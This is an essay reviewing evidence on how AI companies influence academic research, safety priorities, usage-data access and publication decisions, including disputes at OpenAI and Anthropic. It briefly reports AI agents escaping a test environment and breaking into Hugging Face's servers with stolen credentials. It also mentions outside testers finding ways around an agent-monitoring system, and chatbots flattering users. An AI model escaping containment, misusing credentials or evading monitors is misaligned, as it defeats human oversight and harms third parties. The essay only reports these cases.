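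For these researchers, the unadjusted gap was 71%, already far below 202%. After the adjustments, it fell to between 12% and 44%. The lower figure comes from a method that limits the weight of extremely popular papers, and the higher figure from one that gives them more weight. Both figures compare papers written entirely by company authors with papers that have none. Company involvement had its largest effect among the most cited papers, making a paper 54% more likely to be in the top 5%.

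Yue attributes the gain to company resources such as chips, data and engineers. Companies also push researchers towards commercially useful problems, but when a problem interests both the company and other scientists, the researcher gives up little scientifically to get the resources. In line with this explanation, the gain was larger at companies that published more research, which Yue used as a sign of greater resources.

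The comparison controls for differences between people but not between their ideas. A professor might save the most promising ideas for the company team. To test for this, Yue looked only at papers with at least one previous collaborator, because a team with existing ties is less likely to have been formed around one particular idea. The estimate fell only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8%. Yue also argues that researchers would take their best ideas to a company mainly because its resources could improve them, so the benefit would still come from those resources.

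That argument is only partly convincing. A professor might take fashionable ideas to a company simply because it pays for work on them, and fashionable subjects attract citations everywhere. Yue's adjustment for broad academic fields would not remove differences in citations between narrower subjects, such as chatbots and smart wheelchairs. A famous company's name may also bring a paper extra readers. Yue accepts that the main estimate is a "conditional correlation", not a measured causal effect.

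The result also applies to researchers who worked inside companies, most of them senior and well established. A young academic with a company grant gets money but not necessarily the company's data, engineers or largest computers. Yue's estimate therefore cannot explain the higher citation counts that Gnewuch and colleagues found for industry-funded papers.

### Has company involvement narrowed the range of topics?

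If nearly all AI researchers work on one approach, the field will have few alternatives when that approach fails or reaches a limit. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, benefited in the early 2010s from ideas that a minority of researchers had developed over several decades. Some methods that attract little interest today may prove just as useful later.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) studied the range of topics in AI preprints up to 2020. One of its measures squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the results, so a higher total means more concentrated research. If four topics each have 25% of the papers, the total is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the total is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

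The range of topics widened after 2012 as researchers found new uses for deep learning, then stopped widening around 2017. In samples of equal size, papers with company authors covered a narrower range on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and specialised chips. They did less research on health, law, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

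The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for how many papers each published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates gave statistically clear evidence that companies studied a narrower range of topics, and three gave weak evidence of the opposite. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which might have influenced their choice of topics. They also have better equipment than most universities, so they might have concentrated on deep learning anyway.

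Gnewuch and colleagues found only a small difference by funder. In industry-funded papers, 77% of references went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers.

More recent studies show the whole field moving towards large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that by 2025 they had overtaken reinforcement learning and deep learning as the leading topic at three major machine learning conferences. At NeurIPS, the largest conference in that study, older topics such as optimisation lost some of their share but still produced many papers. Some of the apparent narrowing is therefore growth concentrated in large language models. For example, a topic that grows from 200 papers out of 2,000 to 300 out of 6,000 falls from 10% to 5% of the total, even though more people are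 probably working on it.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which followed 150 topics, suggests that deep learning overshadowed other research as it grew. Neither study traces the change to company funding. Researchers tend to adopt methods that work, whoever pays them. But companies developed many of the language models that researchers now study, so it is difficult to separate the method's appeal from the companies' influence.

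University and company research have become more alike. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets that each sector mentioned in language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022. The similarity rose gradually, then much faster from 2018, when researchers began to build on large pre-trained models. Academics may have followed companies, or both may have responded to the same breakthrough. Influence ran in both directions, since more than half of the references in company papers were still to academic work.

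Zhao and colleagues also found that company research became broader in one respect. In the 2000s it formed separate clusters around particular applications, especially machine translation. Deep learning connected those clusters because the same techniques could be used for many tasks.

Joint projects are one way companies could affect what academics study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined papers published with computer code. Mixed teams chose questions and working practices closer to those of companies, and their papers and code were more successful. Purely academic teams remained distinct and still produced most of the papers. Company partners might have changed the academics' approach, or companies might have chosen academics who already worked that way.

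Most academics still do not work with companies, though *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that such collaboration had expanded considerably since about 2010. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural Shifts in Institutional Participation and Collaboration*, found that it remained well below the level expected by chance. If 80% of researchers were academics and 20% worked in industry, for example, random pairing would make 32% of two-person teams mixed (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Universities also continued to publish the most papers after ChatGPT appeared, which leaves a large body of research with no company author.

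Yue's comparison gives the most direct evidence on topics because it compares papers by the same people in the same year. Papers written entirely with company colleagues were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science than those written with university colleagues. They were 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine, a fall of about half from the usual rate, and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry, a fall of about three-quarters. Most of the companies sold software, chips or telecommunications, so one would expect these differences if they were steering research towards their own business.

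But the figures show only how researchers divided their projects between two jobs. A professor might do medical research at the university and language research at the company, and still do as much medical research as before. The field would narrow only if the company job displaced the medical work. Comparing each researcher's whole output before and after taking the company job, as described earlier, would show whether it did.

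Social media research shows more clearly how funding and topics can go together. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published research it examined had industry ties. These ties were especially common in studies of how misinformation is shared and rare in studies of the platforms' own dynamics. Platform companies might well prefer research that looks for the causes of harm in users' choices rather than in their products, but they could produce this pattern just by supporting researchers who already held that view.

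### What counts as evidence of influence

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" appeared in academic papers about two years later than in company papers. Academics may have been copying companies, or they may have had the same ideas and waited longer for the computers to test them. Hagendorff and Meding found no significant difference in how often the two groups used terms related to social impact.

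Färber and Tampakis also cite Hartmann and Henkel, who studied 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016 and found that company and academic papers were comparable in quality and that company papers were not cited significantly more. If industry's advantage appeared only as models grew more expensive, resources explain it better than a lasting difference in talent. But the studies use different samples and methods, so the apparent change over time is uncertain.

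Working inside a well-equipped company probably brings established researchers somewhat more citations, though far fewer than the raw comparison suggests. The evidence is strongest for this effect, and weaker that companies also influence which subjects these researchers choose for their company work. The higher citation counts of industry-funded papers, their slight tendency to cite one another disproportionately, the conflicting results on disruption and the narrower range of company research are all associations that selection alone could produce.

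## Which AI safety questions companies and universities study

Researchers can study the safety of an AI model before its release or once people are using it. Before release, they work on training the model to behave as its developers intend, which is called alignment, and on testing it by scoring its performance on prepared tasks. Once it is in use, they can look for harm to people, such as misinformation, manipulation, or bad medical and financial decisions. Suppose a company tests a health chatbot on 1,000 questions and doctors approve 95% of the answers. The company still doesn't know whether patients who trust the chatbot will put off seeing a doctor, because that depends on what they do over the following months.

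A company has a commercial reason to avoid studying the harm done by AI systems in use, since it might find that a product it sells is hurting people. University researchers have no such product to protect. If profit shapes safety research this way, we would expect companies to study such harm less than universities do.

### How Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, then cut the set roughly in half by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation". They used an OpenAI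 language model to identify which of the remaining papers were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and to assign each of these to one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, ethics and bias, or risks after release.

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half the citations. With credit divided this way, the companies had far more citations across all generative AI research:

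| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the universities. The companies' lead is probably larger than these counts show, because the dataset lacks the final version of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. As with industry papers in general, the companies' staff and computing power may account for much of the lead.

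Alignment and testing account for most of it, and companies' output on both topics grew quickly. Universities came to do most of the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues simplify by treating testing as work done before release. Using two language models as a check, they estimated that 15–35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in use.

### More safety research, but less on high-risk uses

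The study's table lists 383 company papers on safety beside 2,157 on generative AI, and 795 university papers on safety beside 6,104. Dividing one by the other gives the share of research that each sector devotes to safety:

companies: 383 / 2,157 ≈ 17.8%

universities: 795 / 6,104 ≈ 13.0%

Both results are slightly too high. The table labels the larger numbers "all generative AI", but they seem to leave out the safety papers, because all four numbers together add up to the study's total of 9,439. Adding the safety papers back gives

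companies: 383 / (383 + 2,157) ≈ 15.1%

universities: 795 / (795 + 6,104) ≈ 11.5%

When Strauss and colleagues divide credit by authorship, they find that 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities' papers are about safety. Companies have the larger share on all of these calculations.

High-risk uses, by contrast, come up in a larger share of university papers than company papers. The team searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas of risk, and found matches in 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). The rates below are calculated from the team's counts.

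| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
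| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, and a paper can match a search word without being about harm. The finance search matched "finance" or "financial", so it would count a paper on forecasting share prices with a language model. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were also safety papers. Across all eight areas, the share was about 40%.

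The gap between the sectors is also small in absolute terms. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 of these papers over five years instead of 67.

### Is profit the reason?

Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly set the companies' research priorities. Companies devote a larger share of their research to safety than universities do, which is evidence against the idea that profit keeps them away from safety research altogether. They may still prefer safety work that their customers will pay for. That would explain why they publish on accuracy at a higher rate than universities, but on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers, at about a third of the universities' rate.

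Persuasion and flattery fit this version less well. Companies and universities published on the subject at nearly the same rate, although we would expect companies to be especially reluctant to study flattery because it can bring users back, as with GPT-4o. With only 22 papers in total, this is weak evidence either way. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

The universities' record is a bigger problem for the profit explanation. Universities do not sell chatbots, yet about 94% of their papers matched none of the eight areas, so something other than profit must be limiting their work in these areas. Profit could still be the main obstacle inside companies, which may also study harm internally without publishing the results. The comparison therefore gives the profit explanation little support but does not rule it out.

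### Data, liability and research habits

Companies have records of what users ask, how the model replies and what goes wrong. University researchers mostly have to rely on press reports and small public collections of conversations, which helps explain why universities publish so little on harm that occurs when people use AI models. Companies also publish little on this despite having the records, so access to data cannot be the only obstacle.

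Legal liability may deter companies from searching their records for manipulation or bias, because the search may create evidence for someone who later sues them. Strauss and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect both companies that share such records and researchers who examine them. Fear of lawsuits is partly a commercial motive, but a change in the law could reduce this fear without changing who owns the company.

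Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the companies' focus to concern about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Someone with that concern would study the model itself, because they worry about what it might do on its own. Anthropic's founders might well choose alignment research even if it made them no money.

Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on two harms that build up slowly: addiction to AI and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. They searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 and found little attention to either. Of about 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025, 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Two of the papers they found concerned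 addiction, and none concerned deskilling.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons besides profit. Regulation pushes companies towards problems such as discrimination and illegal content. Researchers can spot an offensive answer in a single reply, but to detect dependence they have to follow a person across many conversations, which slows publication. They also think academics have followed companies' priorities, partly because companies have the money, computing power and staff. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests largely on their perception. Their keyword search of AI conferences would also miss work in psychology and medical journals.

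Many companies and nonprofits lack the ethics boards that universities have to review studies of people. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said this makes such studies harder to run outside universities, especially when the topic is risky. Some also doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research.

### Conference papers up to 2025

The neglect of harm in use continued after the period that Strauss and colleagues covered. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The evidence in these papers differed sharply from that in papers on AI ethics, a field concerned with matters such as discrimination and privacy:

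| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

The last row partly reflects Silva and Oduro's deliberately narrow definition of safety, which places most work on social bias under ethics. Even so, fewer than 1 in 20 ethics papers drew on evidence from systems in use, which suggests that researchers have trouble getting it even when they care about the harm.

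In the same data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods for controlling models. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training made up 72%. This is some evidence that fear of catastrophe does not dominate safety research, but such fear may still motivate much of the work in those three areas, and safety researchers often publish outside conferences. Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities, so their results cannot show whether the gap between the sectors has changed.

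Safety researchers may also miss some research on the harm AI systems cause in use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. The safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from models' capabilities, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already occurred. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as not engaging with it.

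### Character.AI: harm that appeared in use

Lawsuits against Character.AI describe the kind of harm that pre-release tests can easily miss. Two former Google employees founded the company in 2021, and its app lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that he had felt he was in love with a chatbot. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI failed to alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

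Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. The settlements leave open whether the chatbots caused the harm. Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued Character.AI. CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that Pennsylvania alleged one chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

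A romantic attachment develops over many conversations, so a test that scores single answers will not detect it. The study by Strauss and colleagues did not include Character.AI, but researchers at the five companies and six universities it did include could have studied such attachments.

Families who sued Character.AI accused it of making its chatbots addictive by design, which would suggest a commercial motive. The product was still unprofitable, so the lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

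The bankruptcy also illustrates how a company's assets limit what it can pay for the harm it causes. Character.AI listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million. If a company with $80 million causes $200 million of harm, at least $120 million of the cost falls on other people, whatever a court decides. A small company therefore has less reason to look for such harm than it would if it had to pay the full cost.

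### Company studies of real use

Since Strauss and colleagues collected their data, large companies have published more on harm from AI systems in use. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. In some conversations Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, and in others it wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

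The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a result awkward for Anthropic, users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others, so a company that trains its models on such ratings may be rewarding the problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, and privacy rules prevented them from tracking users across conversations.

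OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of distress in a given week. It put possible psychosis or mania at 0.07%, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users, which would make 0.15% about 1.2 million people. Many of these users would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures do not measure harm it caused.

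OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Research on how people use models can therefore improve testing before release. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65–80%, but it defined "undesirable" itself and measured the change on conversations that outsiders cannot see.

These studies weaken the claim that companies will not publish research on harm from the use of their products. Both appeared after the first lawsuits over chatbots, so liability may sometimes encourage this research as well as discourage it.

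### How outsiders get usage data

Researchers without a company's help have to find data elsewhere. Character.AI offers them no direct way to request data, so *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a New York University study, used Reddit posts and publicly visible chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) drew on 496 Character.AI conversations donated by users, but only 98 remained after it excluded very short ones and role play unrelated to the user's real identity. Donors may also hold back their most troubling conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European law to request their ChatGPT histories and gave them to researchers.

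In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block unwelcome findings. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

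The teams were more independent than researchers who rely on a company's published analyses, but Anthropic still controlled access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company chose groups it already knew and trusted. Anthropic removed or edited about 2–3% of the result categories, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. The studies also left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude, a gap that Strauss and colleagues had criticised in Anthropic's earlier research.

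OpenAI has concentrated on other subjects. It offers selected outside researchers usage data under a confidentiality agreement, mainly to study questions such as jobs, education and competition (OpenAI, 2026). It is also giving 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, but the offer is aimed at mathematics and science (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). The offer does not include the model weights and training data that people who study AI itself have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse.

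Strauss and colleagues would legally require companies to give access to usage data for high-risk applications. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies could no longer decide which outsiders study their products. But such a system would take a lot of time and work to run if it protected privacy as carefully as Anthropic's trial did. Anthropic found that trial slow and demanding even with three partners.

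## Who decides what is published: OpenAI's economics team and later disputes

Researchers who get access to a company's data may still be unable to publish what they find. University researchers usually decide for themselves when to submit a paper, but company researchers generally need permission from managers who may also be worrying about sales, lawsuits or politics. Between late 2025 and late 2026, disagreements over what researchers could tell outsiders became public at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

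### An economist leaves OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy. Four people told WIRED that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit in frustration, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. One was Tom Cunningham, who had left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports. Some later headlines said "propaganda", a harsher term than the one eWeek quotes.

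Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a memo responding to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it is the one putting the technology into the world. The company denied restricting the team and said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

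The evidence for these claims varies in strength. WIRED's reporters saw Kwon's memo themselves but relied on other people's descriptions of Cunningham's message. The broader claim that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish bad news comes from unnamed sources. Those sources may well be right, but former colleagues of someone who resigned in protest are not neutral. A finished paper that managers had refused to release would be much stronger evidence.

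Kwon's argument is reasonable, since a company that warns of job losses should also try to prevent them. But following it could bias what OpenAI publishes, even if nobody suppresses anything. The team can publish good news immediately because it needs no remedy. If the team has to hold bad news until the company has a remedy to announce, that news will be published later, and some of it may never be.

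OpenAI's published work fits either account, partly because we can't tell from it which studies the company dropped. In 2023, its researchers co-wrote a widely cited estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, so the company was once willing to publish unsettling findings. Cunningham was an author of a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which appeared in September 2025, the month he left. That December, OpenAI published a report in which business customers said its tools saved them 40–60 minutes a day. It later offered usage data to selected outside researchers, including for studies of jobs, which a company determined to hide economic harm would be unlikely to do.

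Before Cunningham, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also left OpenAI over publishing. He resigned in October 2024 and wrote that he wanted to publish more freely. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publication and had helped write OpenAI's, but he said they had become too strict for him. Fortune reported that when he left, OpenAI broke up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist.

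### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was over what employees may tell an outside investigator, which limits what the investigator can publish.

In July, several of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

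OpenAI first told The Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had done.

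Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the firing "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to send the three fired researchers its specific concerns.

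Both sides therefore agree that the dispute involved contact with outside evaluators. They disagree about whether the researchers shared something they should not have, and whether OpenAI used this as an excuse to remove them. OpenAI had good reason to control such contact, because records of a break-in can reveal security weaknesses as well as trade secrets. It had also tolerated open criticism. Korbak had recently written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. But the company removed three of its most vocal safety researchers at once and gave no details. An independent reviewer could settle much of this by reading the messages and checking whether OpenAI had punished other employees who sent similar ones.

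The lack of detail may do harm even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know which message broke the rules will probably send fewer messages to evaluators, including useful ones that the rules allow.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI evidently did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome results, although the testers may have done the work before the firings.

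### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

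According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the material was "commercially sensitive" and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

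METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The report still gave readers several ways to judge how firm that estimate is:

| Published result | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
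| Same index, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last result suggests that some of the apparent speed-up may come from how the index treats Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

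Outsiders can also test the models Anthropic has released. Anthropic's technical document for one of these, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot test those. Readers can also do little to check METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, an estimate METR itself calls very uncertain. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should for questions this important.

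METR has been willing to publish conclusions its host may dislike. In a May 2026 review, it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

It also criticized Anthropic's next risk report, from August, which has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

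The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic had promised to watch for a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Concern about helping rivals does not easily explain the public wording. A rival might learn something from data on which training methods worked, but it would learn almost nothing from being told that Anthropic's pace of progress had perhaps doubled. But Anthropic did let METR publish the criticism, so readers eventually learned of the difference.

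### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But as late as 5 October, both companies were still asking evaluators to accept strict control over what they published, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

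By 15 October Anthropic had settled on three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything, except what Anthropic redacts |
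| Third, currently METR | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Much the same as the second level |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it hides. Anthropic also says it can demand only "narrowly defined" redactions from METR and cannot veto its findings. These terms are stricter than the agreement for the November report, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. Work on that report had begun earlier in the year. Even METR cannot see customer data or the design of the models.

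The approval rule at the first level makes some sense while a company and an evaluator get to know each other. But it gives Anthropic the most control over evaluators that may need its goodwill to gain more access. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more freedom once SecureBio finishes reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, which gives SecureBio a reason to soften any criticism.

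### The transparency index and Google DeepMind

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies than these episodes do. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company says which data it trained on and how much computing power it used. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, which looks like a sharp turn towards secrecy.

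Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The team revised many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The 2024 average was also unusually high. It had risen from 37 mainly because companies disclosed new facts in reports they wrote for the index. In 2025, however, several companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report.

The declines also varied widely among companies that had been scored before. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points these six companies lost. The index is good evidence that large AI developers disclose little, but weaker evidence that the leading labs suddenly became more secretive in 2025.

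Commercial motives do not always lead to secrecy. IBM, also a for-profit company, scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and those customers may want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

The evidence about Google DeepMind comes mostly from staff. Current and former researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had made publishing harder. They said it could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and was especially reluctant to release results that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad.

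Google's wish to keep useful methods from rivals is understandable, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer design that Google published in 2017. A six-month delay is also long enough to protect a lead in such a close race, and the public still gets the paper eventually. Holding back a paper because it makes Gemini look bad is harder to defend, since it deprives customers of information they need and does little to protect an invention. The staff's account is plausible, because the company had cited commercial interests the year before as a reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code.

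### How outsiders could tell security from commerce

Some secrecy protects the public. A paper that explains how to disable a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer has fixed the problem. Commercial secrecy can also be legitimate, as the case of Isomorphic's drug engine suggested. The public is worst served when a company hides unfavourable results by calling them dangerous or confidential.

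The kind of information a company withholds is often the best clue to its reasons. Conclusions are seldom dangerous in the way that instructions can be. Hardly anyone could misuse a finding that AI reduces hiring in some occupation, so security would be a poor reason to withhold the kind of research Cunningham's team did. Privacy might justify removing details about users, and doubts about quality might justify a delay.

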